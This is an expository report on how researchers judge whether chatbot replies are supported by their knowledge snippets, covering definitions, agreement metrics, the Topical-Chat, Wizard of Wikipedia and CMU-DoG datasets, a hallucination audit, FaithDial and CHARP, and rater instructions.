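# Groundedness of dialogue responses: checking whether a reply is supported by its knowledge snippet

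## What it means for a reply to be supported by its snippet

Groundedness, in research on dialogue systems, is the relation between a chatbot's reply and the text it was given as a basis for that reply. A chatbot that is given such a text is called knowledge-grounded. At each turn, a person or a search component selects the text, called the knowledge snippet, which may be one sentence or several hundred words long. A language model then writes the reply from the snippet and the conversation so far. Nothing forces the model to keep to the snippet, so the reply may misreport it, add material from elsewhere or ignore it.

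Researchers use "groundedness" in two senses. Some mean that the snippet supports what the reply asserts, while others mean only that the reply uses the snippet. A groundedness score is hard to interpret without knowing which sense its creators meant.

A chatbot that answers from a supplied document, such as a contract or a patient leaflet, is of little use if users cannot rely on its answers to match what the document says. Strong models still fall short of this. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on questions about supplied documents, and the best gave a grounded and responsive answer 74.2 percent of the time.

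Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, define the chatbot's task formally. At turn n, the system has a history H = (u₁, …, uₙ₋₁) of earlier utterances and some knowledge K. It must produce a reply that is coherent with H and supported by some non-empty part of K. Checking the reply means using the history, the knowledge snippet and the reply to reach a verdict, which is either a label or a score. A checker is an automatic method for doing this, and a judge is a checker that consists of a general language model with a prompt.

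A reply is supported when everything it asserts follows from the snippet, read with the conversation so far. It is contradicted when the snippet rules out even one of its assertions, and unverifiable when it asserts something the snippet neither establishes nor rules out, even if that assertion is true.

### Four questions about five replies

In an invented example, a user writes, "I rewatched Space Jam last night." The chatbot's snippet reads, "Space Jam, released in 1996, is the highest-grossing basketball film." The table gives five possible replies and the answers to four questions about each. A question mark in brackets means careful readers could disagree about that cell.

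| Reply | Does it use the snippet? | Does the snippet support it? | Is it true in the world? | Does it suit the conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "No hoops movie has ever earned more than that one" | Yes | Yes | No (?) | Yes |
| B: "Space Jam was released in 1986" | Yes (?) | No, contradicted | No | Yes |
| C: "Michael Jordan plays himself in Space Jam" | No (?) | No, unverifiable | Yes | Yes |
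| D: "I loved it as a kid" | No | No, unverifiable (?) | Nothing to look up (?) | Yes |
| E: "That's interesting, tell me more" | No | Asserts nothing (?) | Nothing to look up | Yes (?) |

Use is the least demanding of the four. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, collected human ratings of replies in Topical-Chat, a corpus of conversations in which the speakers had facts and articles to draw on. Their "Uses Knowledge" rating is 0 if the reply does not mention or refer to the fact and 1 if it uses the fact well. Reply B falls between these because it mentions the release date but gets it wrong. Reply C names the film the snippet is about but uses neither of the snippet's facts. This rating has since been called "groundedness" in a judge prompt for Topical-Chat in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), where the judge checks whether the response "uses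 that fact".

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing support by putting "According to the source" in front of a statement and asking whether an ordinary hearer would affirm the result. The test requires a statement that makes sense alone, and many replies don't make sense alone. In the paper's example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". The statement to test is that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. Rashkin and colleagues call this restatement an explicature.

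The explicature of reply A is "No basketball film has ever earned more than Space Jam", and the snippet supports it. But we know what "that one" refers to only from the user's turn. If the user had rewatched Hoosiers, another basketball film, the same snippet would contradict the same reply. A rater who saw only the snippet and the reply would probably assume that "that one" meant the only film the snippet names, and so would judge A correctly but get the Hoosiers case wrong. To guard against this, Rashkin and colleagues have raters first use the history and the reply to decide whether the reply is intelligible, and show them the source only afterwards.

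Whether a reply is supported is separate from whether it is true. Space Jam earned about $250 million worldwide and was the highest-grossing basketball film until the 2022 Japanese animated film The First Slam Dunk earned more. So the snippet is out of date, and reply A is supported but false. (The question mark is there because Space Jam is still ahead in estimated tickets sold.) Reply C is true but unsupported, since Jordan does play himself but nobody could learn that from the snippet. *Rome was built in 1776* (Santhanam, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2021) calls a reply factually consistent when it agrees with the supplied knowledge and factually correct when it agrees with the world.

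In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), a reply is grounded if the set of claims it makes lies inside the set of claims that the evidence supports. The set of true claims is different, and neither of these last two sets has to contain the other. The paper calls a reply like C, which is true but goes beyond the evidence, a "lucky hallucination".

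Although users want truth, one reason to check for support instead is that a rater can judge it from the texts provided, while checking truth may take research. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) give another reason in *LaMDA*, a paper on a Google dialogue model. They concede that grounding does not guarantee accuracy, but say it lets users judge a reply by the reliability of its source.

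The word "hallucination" can refer to output that is unsupported or output that is false. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), it once meant output with no basis in the input, and now also covers false output. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, therefore distinguishes factuality hallucination, which conflicts with world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucination, which conflicts with what the model received. In this report, a hallucination is a claim that contradicts the supplied knowledge or can't be verified from that knowledge and the conversation. This is the narrower definition used in *HalluDial* (2024), a dialogue benchmark.

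Finally, raters can reward a false reply for fitting the conversation. The rater guide of Mehri and Eskenazi also uses Space Jam as an example. One sample reply says the film is the highest-grossing basketball movie of all time and gets the middle mark for maintaining context. Another leaves out the word "basketball", which makes the claim badly false, but gets the top mark because it connects the film to an earlier remark about players going broke. These marks are correct because they are for continuing the conversation, which the second reply does better.

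Making a reply fit the conversation better can also make it less supported by its snippet, and vice versa. In *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024) deleted words from the input to a model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, a corpus of conversations built on Wikipedia passages. Deleting parts of the conversation history raised an automatic score for support and lowered one for fit, while deleting parts of the snippet had the opposite effect. Human judgements show a similar trade-off. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) had two linguists label 200 replies from a model designed to stay close to its snippet. The model hallucinated in 36 percent of its replies, compared with 62 percent for the human-written replies in the corpus. But 42 percent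 of the model's replies were supported and uncooperative, compared with 8.5 percent of the human ones, and many of these copied large parts of the snippet while ignoring what the other speaker had said.

### Opinions and small talk

Definitions of support agree well enough on A, B and C. They part over D and E.

The strict view counts D as unsupported even though it is a statement about the speaker. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021) forbids subjective information, including invented traits such as "I love dogs, too!", and the 2022 audit by Dziri and colleagues counts opinions, feelings and personal experiences as hallucination. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) is less strict. Its annotators ignore an opinion that accompanies grounded information, but mark a reply as hallucinated if it contains only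 opinion. D would fail under this rule, but would pass if it also included a correct remark about the film's earnings. Santhanam and colleagues exclude such replies as non-verifiable before anyone judges consistency, which removed a third of the otherwise appropriate replies in their study.

In the 2022 audit, personal disclosure made up 50.9 percent of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia and 61.5 percent of those in Topical-Chat. Exempting opinions would therefore remove roughly half or more of the recorded hallucinations without changing any replies. A strict rule with no such exemption seems better for a chatbot meant to inform, since a chatbot has no personal experiences to report. But if the chatbot is meant to keep someone company, the strict rule would penalise much of what makes the conversation enjoyable.

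Reply E is generic, meaning that it asserts nothing specific and would fit into almost any conversation. Under the set definition, every snippet supports it, because its set of claims is empty and the empty set is a subset of every set. Rashkin and colleagues define attribution only for declarative statements and leave questions to later work, so E cannot pass their test. Dziri and colleagues, in their 2021 benchmark, give generic replies a separate label because, they argue, a checker should not treat an acknowledgement as being as bad as a misleading claim. Thoppilan and colleagues define groundedness as the share of supported replies among those that make claims about the external world, which excludes "That's a great idea". Such a reply does lower their informativeness score, which is calculated over all replies.

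Cheng and colleagues accept claims that need no grounding, then run a second check that disqualifies replies that don't address the request. In one of their examples, a user asks why a company's revenue fell, and the reply that the company "faced challenges" is grounded but doesn't help the user.

Under the strictest count, one of the five invented replies is supported, or 20 percent. Counting D and E as supported raises the rate to 60 percent, and excluding both makes it one in three.

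### Inference labels and the basic statistics

Many checkers rely on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). With the snippet as premise and the reply as hypothesis, entailment corresponds to support. B is a contradiction, C is neutral, and A is an entailment once "that one" is replaced with the name of the film. The neutral label causes a problem because it covers C, D and E alike. When Dziri and colleagues tested NLI models, they mapped neutral to their generic category, which groups a specific claim like C with pleasantries. Chawla and colleagues, who scored support by how likely an NLI model found entailment, point out that a system can maximise this score by repeating the evidence word for word.

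To test a checker, researchers compare its verdicts with human ones. Suppose that people find 20 of 100 replies unsupported, and that a checker flags 25, of which 15 are among those 20. Its precision is the share of its flags that are right, 15/25 = 0.60. Its recall is the share of unsupported replies that it caught, 15/20 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67, and it is low whenever either is low. Some authors treat the supported replies as the class to find, which gives different figures for the same checker, and macro-F1 averages the F1 of both classes. (F1 also serves as a measure of word overlap between two texts, where precision and recall count shared words.)

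Accuracy is a misleading measure of a checker when most replies are grounded. If 80 percent are grounded, a checker that never flags anything is right 80 percent of the time. Cheng and colleagues compared judges on 320 human-rated replies, about four-fifths of them grounded. Gemini 1.5 Pro with the older of two prompts had the highest accuracy, 80.9 percent, but its F1 on the ungrounded replies was only 24.7 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the newer prompt had an accuracy of 75.9 percent but an F1 of 46.2 on the ungrounded replies. The researchers selected judges by macro-F1 and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash with the newer prompt as one of their two.

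Researchers usually compare checkers' scores with human grades using a rank correlation, most often Spearman's, which replaces each value with its rank and correlates the ranks. The result is 1 if the two orderings match, −1 if one reverses the other and near 0 if they are unrelated. With n items and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Because the correlation depends only on order, a checker whose scores all lie between 0.90 and 0.99 can correlate perfectly with human grades, and its user can still have no idea which score separates supported replies from unsupported ones.

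Human raters also disagree with one another, and some of their agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement with the formula (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement between two raters and pₑ is the rate expected from how often each of them uses each label. If the checker above and the human verdict are treated as two raters, they agree on 85 replies in 100, chance alone would give 65, and kappa is 0.20/0.35, or 0.57. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, also handles missing ratings and can give small disagreements less weight than large ones. Mehri and Eskenazi preferred correlation to kappa for their raters because a rating of 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is. Their raters' average pairwise correlation on "Uses Knowledge" in Topical-Chat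 was 0.71.

Agreement between annotators on whether a reply is supported varies widely in published work. The two linguists in the 2022 audit by Dziri and colleagues reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 on Wizard of Wikipedia, and crowdworkers reached 0.75 on the same corpus. Santhanam and colleagues, also using crowdworkers, got a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15 for factual consistency and 0.21 for hallucination, both little better than chance.

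## The dialogue datasets and how their snippets were attached

Much of the research on groundedness in dialogue relies on three English collections of conversations between people: Topical-Chat, Wizard of Wikipedia and CMU-DoG. In all three, crowdworkers had reading material on their screens while they chatted. Researchers turn the conversations into examples, each consisting of the dialogue so far, a snippet from the reading material and the reply that the person wrote, called the gold reply. Often the person did not write the gold reply from that snippet. In Topical-Chat, researchers used a formula to choose the snippet after the conversation was over.

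### Topical-Chat

*Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2019) describes about 11,000 conversations, with some 248,000 messages, collected at Amazon to help researchers build chatbots for open-ended conversation. To give the crowdworkers something to talk about, the researchers chose 300 entities that people had often brought up with chatbots in an earlier competition, covering eight topics from fashion (20 entities) to movies (66). For each entity, they took the opening section of the Wikipedia article and either cut it to a paragraph or two or summarised it in at most 150 words. Crowdworkers found eight to ten fun facts about each entity on Reddit. The researchers also gathered 3,088 Washington Post articles from 2018, each 600 to 1,000 words long and mentioning at least three of the entities.

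Each conversation started from one article and the three entities it mentioned most often. Each speaker got a reading set drawn from this material, in one of four configurations.

| Configuration | Washington Post article | Wikipedia openings | Fun facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both speakers | Same for both | Different for each speaker |
| B | Both speakers | Shortened for one, summarised for the other | Same for both |
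| C | Neither speaker | Same for both | Same for both |
| D | Both speakers | Same for both | Same for both |

The speakers had no set roles, and each conversation had to run for at least 20 turns. The reading in A and B was unequal so that each speaker would have something to teach the other.

While waiting for an answer, speakers recorded where their own message had come from. They could choose one or more of the three groups of facts (one for each entity), the four quarters of the article and "Personal Knowledge". The people who wrote the gold replies were therefore free to ignore their reading, and when they did use it, they recorded only the section they had drawn on, not the sentence.

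### Attaching a sentence to a reply

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained knowledge-grounded models that took one sentence of knowledge per turn. For each turn, they chose the sentence whose wording was most similar to the gold reply.

First, they split the speaker's reading set into sentences. Next, they turned each sentence and the gold reply into a vector, which has one number for every word in the vocabulary. They calculated these numbers by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which in its usual form gives a word the weight

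tf × log(N / df)

where tf is how many times the word occurs in the sentence, N is the number of sentences in all the reading sets, and df is how many of those sentences contain the word. A word that is absent gets 0, and a word that turns up everywhere, such as "the", gets very little. Finally, they calculated the cosine similarity between the gold reply and each sentence, and kept the sentence with the highest:

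k̂ = argmax over kᵢ in R of (x · kᵢ) / (‖x‖ ‖kᵢ‖)

Here R is the reading set, kᵢ is the vector for its i-th sentence and x is the vector for the gold reply. The numerator multiplies the two weights of each shared word and adds the results. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors keeps a sentence from scoring highly just for being long. The similarity is 0 if the two texts share no words and 1 if they contain the same words in the same proportions.

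This can go wrong when a speaker paraphrases. Suppose a reading set includes these two sentences:

- "Space Jam, released in 1996, is the highest-grossing basketball film."
- "Michael Jordan has earned more from shoes than from basketball."

The speaker reads the sentence about the film and writes, "No hoops movie has ever earned more than that one." The reply has no words in common with that sentence, so their similarity is 0. But it shares "has", "earned", "more" and "than" with the sentence about shoes. If common words weigh 1 and the others weigh 4, the numerator of the similarity is 4² + 1 + 1 + 1 = 19. The squared lengths are 55 for the reply and 87 for the sentence, so the similarity is 19/√(55 × 87) = 0.27. The sentence about shoes is therefore attached to the reply, and the dataset pairs an accurate paraphrase with a sentence that doesn't support it. A checker that compares the two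 will label the reply unsupported.

The formula always returns a sentence, even for a reply that uses nothing from the reading set. If a speaker ticks only "Personal Knowledge" and talks about a childhood pet, the reply is still matched to whichever sentence shares a word or two with it. The average message is about 20 words long, so a speaker can easily include two facts from different sentences, but the formula keeps only one.

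Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had people rate how effectively 150 gold replies used the attached sentence, on a scale from 0 to 3. The average was 1.92, so the match is usually reasonable but far from perfect.

A deployed chatbot can't choose its snippet this way, since it has no gold reply to compare with. Hedayatnia, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Policy-Driven Neural Response Generation for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems*, instead compared each sentence with the previous turn, and gave the model no knowledge unless the best similarity was above 0.2. A cut-off removes some chance matches, though the shoe sentence would have passed this one. Using the previous turn also means that the snippet is a sentence resembling what the other speaker has just said, and the person who wrote the gold reply may have had something different in mind.

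### Wizard of Wikipedia and CMU-DoG

Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) built the *Wizard of Wikipedia* dataset from 22,311 conversations between a "wizard", who could see text from Wikipedia, and an "apprentice", who could not. Each conversation started from one of 1,365 topics, such as Gouda cheese or bowling. Before each wizard turn, a search system displayed the opening paragraphs of articles related to the last two turns, along with the first ten sentences of the article on the topic. The wizard clicked on one sentence, or on "no sentence used", and then wrote a reply.

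The click is good evidence that the wizard meant to use the sentence, but weaker evidence of what went into the reply. The instructions told wizards to present the text in a fun and engaging way rather than parrot it, and wizards could add whatever they liked. Dinan and colleagues noticed that both speakers mixed facts with personal feelings. They also tested whether models could predict the wizard's choice from the conversation, and the best one picked the same sentence 25.5 percent of the time on familiar topics, compared with 2.7 percent for random guessing. A chatbot built on that model would usually reply from a different snippet than the human did.

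For CMU-DoG, presented in *A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations*, Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black (2018) collected 4,112 conversations about 30 films. They divided the information on each film into four sections, one with basic facts and reviews and three that each described a key scene. Speakers saw the first section at the start and another after every few turns, and the snippet for a reply is the section the conversation had reached. Zhou and colleagues encouraged speakers to discuss each new section but did not require it. According to the worker instructions, a new paragraph might appear beneath the previous one, so a speaker could still have been looking at an earlier section.

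In 2,128 of these conversations, only one speaker had the document. That speaker had to persuade the other to watch or avoid the film, and was not allowed to use personal knowledge. In the other 1,984, both speakers had the document and had to discuss it and show whether they liked the film. Zhou and colleagues measured how many word sequences each conversation shared with its document, and rated 1,443 of the 4,112 conversations (35 percent) as low quality because they shared so few.

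Other researchers have since changed these snippets. *Improving Factual Consistency for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems via Knowledge Enhancement and Alignment* (2023) splits the CMU-DoG documents into sentences and keeps the most relevant one, to make the snippets about as long as those in Wizard of Wikipedia. Two papers' results on "CMU-DoG" can therefore come from models that were given quite different text.

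The unmodified snippets differ greatly in length. Dziri and colleagues, who audited all three datasets in 2022, give averages of 27 words for Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 for CMU-DoG and 300 for Topical-Chat. Their Topical-Chat snippets are too long to be the single sentences that the TF-IDF formula returns. One example snippet is a Wikipedia paragraph about Google plus a list of Reddit facts, much like the groups of facts that speakers could name as a source. Length matters because if one sentence supports a reply, so does any consistent passage that contains the sentence. If the annotators had seen only one sentence from each passage, they would have found at least as many unsupported replies.

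### The 2022 audit

Dziri and colleagues wanted to know whether chatbots pick up hallucination from the conversations that researchers train them on. They took 200 gold replies at random from the training portion of each dataset, leaving out Wizard turns where the speaker had selected no sentence. Two students with a background in linguistics then gave each reply one of five labels:

- **Entailment:** the snippet fully supports the reply.
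- **Hallucination:** the snippet does not support what the reply conveys, even if it is true.
- **Partial hallucination:** the snippet supports part of the reply but not the rest.
- **Generic:** the reply is vague and conveys no facts, such as "Sounds good".
- **Uncooperative:** the snippet supports the reply, but the reply doesn't cooperate with the other speaker.

The paper gives an example of an uncooperative reply from a Wizard conversation. The apprentice can't find a job, is thinking of going back to school and asks what the wizard does. The wizard answers that marketing creates customers and keeps them happy, closely paraphrasing the snippet.

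The two linguists agreed about as well on CMU-DoG (Fleiss' kappa of 0.85) and Topical-Chat (0.83) as they had on Wizard of Wikipedia. They then labelled 200 replies from each of three models, GPT-2, DoHA and CTRL, trained on each dataset. GPT-2 is a general language model, and DoHA handles the snippet and the conversation separately. CTRL is a version of GPT-2 with control codes that steer it towards objective statements that the snippet supports.

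The table gives percentages of replies. The paper doesn't list generic replies for the models, so those figures are 100% minus the total of the other four labels.

| Dataset | Writer | Fully hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Entailed | Uncooperative | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | People (gold) | 19.7 | 42.3 | 24.1 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| | GPT-2 | 66.0 | 15.2 | 11.7 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
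| | DoHA | 39.6 | 28.9 | 12.7 | 7.1 | 11.7 |
| | CTRL | 31.0 | 5.0 | 19.5 | 42.0 | 2.5 |
| CMU-DoG | People (gold) | 61.4 | 5.1 | 16.2 | 4.1 | 13.2 |
| | GPT-2 | 75.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| | DoHA | 62.5 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| | CTRL | 62.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 17.0 | 2.5 |
| Topical-Chat | People (gold) | 46.8 | 17.1 | 22.9 | 0.5 | 12.7 |
| | GPT-2 | 70.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| | DoHA | 53.0 | 25.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
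| | CTRL | 48.5 | 16.7 | 12.1 | 20.7 | 2.0 |

Full and partial hallucinations together make up a similar share of gold replies in all three datasets, at 62.0 percent in Wizard of Wikipedia, 66.5 percent in CMU-DoG and 63.9 percent in Topical-Chat. But the datasets differ in how often people used their snippets. Replies that contain something the snippet supports, which are those labeled entailed, uncooperative or partly hallucinated, make up about 75 percent of gold replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, 41 percent in Topical-Chat and 25 percent in CMU-DoG. Wizards had just clicked on a sentence, and they generally worked it into their reply and added something of their own. Speakers in the other two datasets more often left the snippet out.

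Four crowdworkers also labelled 4,000 gold replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and found hallucinations in 74.4 percent of them, compared with the linguists' 62.0 percent. Sampling error on 200 replies is about seven percentage points either way, which isn't enough to explain the gap. The crowdworkers probably applied the label more readily.

Personal disclosure, such as opinions and feelings, made up most of the hallucinations in CMU-DoG (56.2 percent), as it did in the other two datasets. In the example with the Google snippet, someone says the company's services are good but intrude on people's lives. Few people would call this an error, but the linguists labelled it a hallucination because the snippet's facts are about things like traffic maps and goats that keep the grass short.

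If disclosure didn't count, the overall rates would fall to roughly 30 percent for Wizard of Wikipedia, 29 for CMU-DoG and 25 for Topical-Chat, and Topical-Chat would go from slightly worse than Wizard of Wikipedia to the best of the three. These figures are rough because a reply that gives an opinion may also contain an unsupported fact. The people who collected the data had also invited much of this content. Topical-Chat offered "Personal Knowledge" as a source, and speakers in half of the CMU-DoG conversations had to show whether they liked the film. The audit therefore shows that the replies are poor models for a chatbot that is supposed to keep to its snippet, but not that the speakers were misinforming each other.

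GPT-2's overall hallucination rate was higher than that of the human-written gold replies it was trained on, by 19.2 points on Wizard of Wikipedia, 15.0 on CMU-DoG and 15.1 on Topical-Chat. The paper's text describes these as increases in full hallucination, but in its table they are increases in the overall rate. DoHA's rate was 14.1 points higher than that of the gold replies on Topical-Chat. It was only about 6 points higher on the other two datasets, and increases that small could be due to chance in samples of this size.

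CTRL avoided hallucination on Wizard of Wikipedia but was less cooperative. It had this problem to a lesser degree on the other two datasets, where 17.0 percent of its replies on CMU-DoG and 20.7 percent on Topical-Chat were uncooperative. It hallucinated about as often as people did on those datasets, so it gained little from being less cooperative. An evaluation that measured only support would count the uncooperative replies as successes. CTRL would then score 32.8 percent on Topical-Chat, compared with 23.4 percent for human speakers, even though only 12.1 percent of its replies were both supported and cooperative.

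Dziri and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger sample for their 2021 benchmark, in which annotators labeled 12,288 replies from four models trained on each of the three datasets. About 70 percent of the replies were not fully supported. Models trained on Topical-Chat did worst, followed by those trained on CMU-DoG and then Wizard of Wikipedia.

### FaithDial

One way to fix unsupported gold replies is to rewrite them. For *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers edit 5,649 Wizard of Wikipedia conversations so that the wizard became a bot that relied only on its snippet. They chose this dataset because its snippets are short and few of its replies are fully hallucinated, so more of the original text could be kept.

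Editors replaced unsupported content with information from the snippet, which they had to put in their own words. They added something from the snippet to generic replies and rewrote uncooperative ones to fit the conversation. If the snippet didn't answer the user's question, the bot had to say it didn't know and then offer something else from the snippet. In one conversation, a user who is afraid of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. In the original reply, the wizard claims to love it. In the edited version, the bot says it can't surf, sympathises about the sharks and describes how surfers ride a wave towards the shore.

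The editors changed 84.7 percent of the wizard's replies. They also changed 28.1 percent of the other speaker's messages so that those messages would still make sense. Three new workers checked 500 edited replies and found 94.4 percent of them faithful, compared with 20.9 percent of the replies in Wizard of Wikipedia.

Models trained on FaithDial's edited conversations hallucinated less. Human raters found hallucinations in 55.8 percent of replies from T5, a 2019 language model, after training on Wizard of Wikipedia, and in 23.2 percent after training on FaithDial. Some of the benefit carried over to other datasets. On Topical-Chat, the FaithDial version of T5 hallucinated in 41.0 percent of replies, compared with 71.4 percent for a version trained on Topical-Chat itself. But raters found the supported replies of the FaithDial version less cooperative and less engaging.

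The researchers also trained a checker, the FaithDial critic, to tell faithful replies from hallucinated ones, but it found far fewer hallucinations than people did. The best model in the human evaluation was a T5 with extra training to make the same distinction. The critic flagged 1.4 percent of its replies, whereas human raters found hallucinations in 19.9 percent. One possible reason is that many of the critic's examples of faithful replies were edited ones, so it may have learned to recognise the editors' style as well as whether the snippet supports the reply.

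### CHARP's objection

Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024), in *CHARP*, argue that the editing introduced a new problem because models trained on FaithDial learn to paraphrase the snippet and ignore the conversation. They trained GODEL, a dialogue model, on FaithDial and then tested it with parts of the conversation missing. When GODEL had the whole conversation, the critic flagged 0.3 percent of its replies. When they deleted the entire conversation, including the user's last message, the critic flagged none. The replies became only slightly less like the gold ones, with their score on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, falling from 15.5 to 13.1.

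They also built a test in which the right reply depends on the conversation. Starting from 1,080 FaithDial examples, they edited each snippet to include one relevant fact and one distracting fact. In one example, a user mentions early on that their sister is a baker in France, and later asks where else she could find good opportunities. According to the snippet, France has 34,000 bakeries and Germany about 10,000. A good reply suggests Germany, but the model recited both figures. Each example also has an easy version, in which the last message contains everything needed. In the easy version of this one, the user mentions France again when asking.

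Human annotators judged only 10 to 13 percent of replies correct on the hard version, depending on the model. On the easy version the figure was only 21 to 23 percent, so forgetting earlier turns can't be the main problem. About two-thirds of replies on both versions either recited the whole snippet, including the distraction, or gave only the distraction. The models may have learned from FaithDial to repeat everything in a snippet.

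To test whether FaithDial was the cause, Ghaddar and colleagues compared two versions of Llama-2-7B, a small open model: one trained on FaithDial and one given only three examples in its prompt. The trained version was correct 36 percent of the time on the easy test and 27 percent on the hard one, compared with 26 and 13 percent for the prompted version. But the trained version repeated the whole snippet or the distraction in just over half of its replies, while the prompted version did so in about a tenth. The prompted version's usual mistakes were adding outside information or getting things badly wrong.

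Ghaddar and colleagues conclude that models trained on FaithDial lose the ability to take account of the conversation. The Llama results support only the narrower claim that FaithDial taught the model to recite, since the model was no better at answering from the conversation without FaithDial. Larger models with three examples in the prompt did much better than Llama did with or without FaithDial. Mixtral, an open model, got 64 percent right on the hard test, and ChatGPT got 56 percent.

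The critic also performed badly. It flagged 16 percent of the correct replies that annotators had written for CHARP, but only 0.6 percent of GODEL's replies to the hard version, most of which were wrong. The critic compares a reply only with the snippet, and a snippet about bakeries doesn't support a suggestion that someone's sister could move to Germany. Similarly, FaithDial's formal definition of faithfulness lists the conversation as an input but requires some part of the snippet to entail the reply on its own.

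### Newer models

The models in these studies are old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Researchers still use FaithDial, often to test a method on small open models. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for Llama-2-7B-chat on FaithDial and Wizard of Wikipedia. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) uses FaithDial replies from five families of open models, including Llama and Gemma, to study how well automatic measures detect hallucination.

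*Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (Ali, Zoabi and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Dream-7B. It is a diffusion language model, which refines a whole reply over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. A judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated 93 percent of its replies unfaithful. After the researchers adjusted the model's weights to dampen internal patterns associated with hallucination, the rate fell to 50 percent. The FaithDial critic measured a much smaller drop, from 85.9 to 75.4 percent on the full test set. It is unclear how much of the original 93 percent was misinformation, because a general chat model won't necessarily keep to a 27-word snippet, and anything it adds counts as unfaithful even if it is true.

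The closest recent evidence for frontier models comes from other tasks. The FACTS leaderboard tests answers about supplied documents, but not within a running conversation. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) does test conversations, which start from 950 questions about law, medicine, research and coding. The strongest setup, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated about 30 percent of the time. However, the models had to find and cite their own sources, so an error could come from a bad search or from misreporting a good source. A chatbot that is given its snippet can make only the second kind of error.

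## Choosing labels and instructing human raters

To test a checker, researchers need replies labelled by people, and those labels depend on the raters' instructions. Whoever writes the instructions has to decide how much text gets one label, which labels to offer, what counts as evidence and what to do with replies like "I loved it as a kid". Published schemes differ so much on these points that the error rate for the five Space Jam replies can range from 20 to 75 percent.

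### How much text gets one label

A rater can label the whole reply, each sentence or each claim. In theory the choice doesn't affect the final verdict, because a reply is supported only if every part of it is. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, apply this rule to TRIVIA+, a set of answers to questions about supplied documents. Their raters label each sentence Supported, Contradicted, Not Mentioned or Supplementary, and one Contradicted or Not Mentioned sentence makes the whole answer unfaithful.

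Raters who give a long text a single label seem to let small errors through. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) took summaries that already had one label each, had five open language models judge every sentence, and combined the verdicts as a minimum and a mean. The minimum is 0 if any sentence is unfaithful, and the mean is the share of sentences that are faithful, so a three-sentence summary with one error has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. If raters follow the strict rule that one unfaithful sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, their labels should track the minimum. Instead, the labels correlated better with the mean for all five models in two of the four collections, and for three of the five models in the other two.

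One of the two clear cases, HaluEval, is poor evidence about people because *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists its annotator as ChatGPT. The other, AggreFact-Other, is more convincing. All five models found an unfaithful sentence in 40 percent of the summaries labelled faithful, and a human reviewer confirmed 22 of the 28 flagged sentences they checked. Chatbot replies are often only a sentence or two long, which makes errors harder to miss. But Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern within single sentences when they compared each sentence's label with verdicts on its separate claims.

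Splitting a text can hide errors too. Rashkin and colleagues point out that a source may support two passages separately but not together, for instance if the text puts events in the wrong order. They define attribution sentence by sentence, but had their raters judge whole outputs. Dziri and colleagues also label whole replies in BEGIN, their 2021 benchmark. An early version of BEGIN had a label for each sentence, according to *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of consistency checkers. A rater who marks each claim and then rereads the whole reply would avoid both problems, but would take longer.

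### The AIS procedure

Rashkin and colleagues' framework, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), has two stages. In the first, the rater sees the conversation and the reply but not the source, and decides whether all the information in the reply is interpretable. In an example from the instructions, a user asks how many championships Michael Jordan won, and the system answers, "it is the best team in the NBA". The rater can't tell what "it" refers to, so they answer no and the reply doesn't move on to the second stage.

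If the reply is interpretable, the rater sees the source and decides whether it fully supports everything in the reply. Under the instructions, raters work out what the reply means from the conversation alone, then apply the "according to" test. A reply fails if it adds even a small unsupported detail, such as "late 1904" when the source gives only 1904 as the year the New York subway opened. Raters must ignore whether the source is trustworthy and whether the reply is relevant. They can also flag an item and skip it, for example if the text is corrupted or the source requires expert knowledge.

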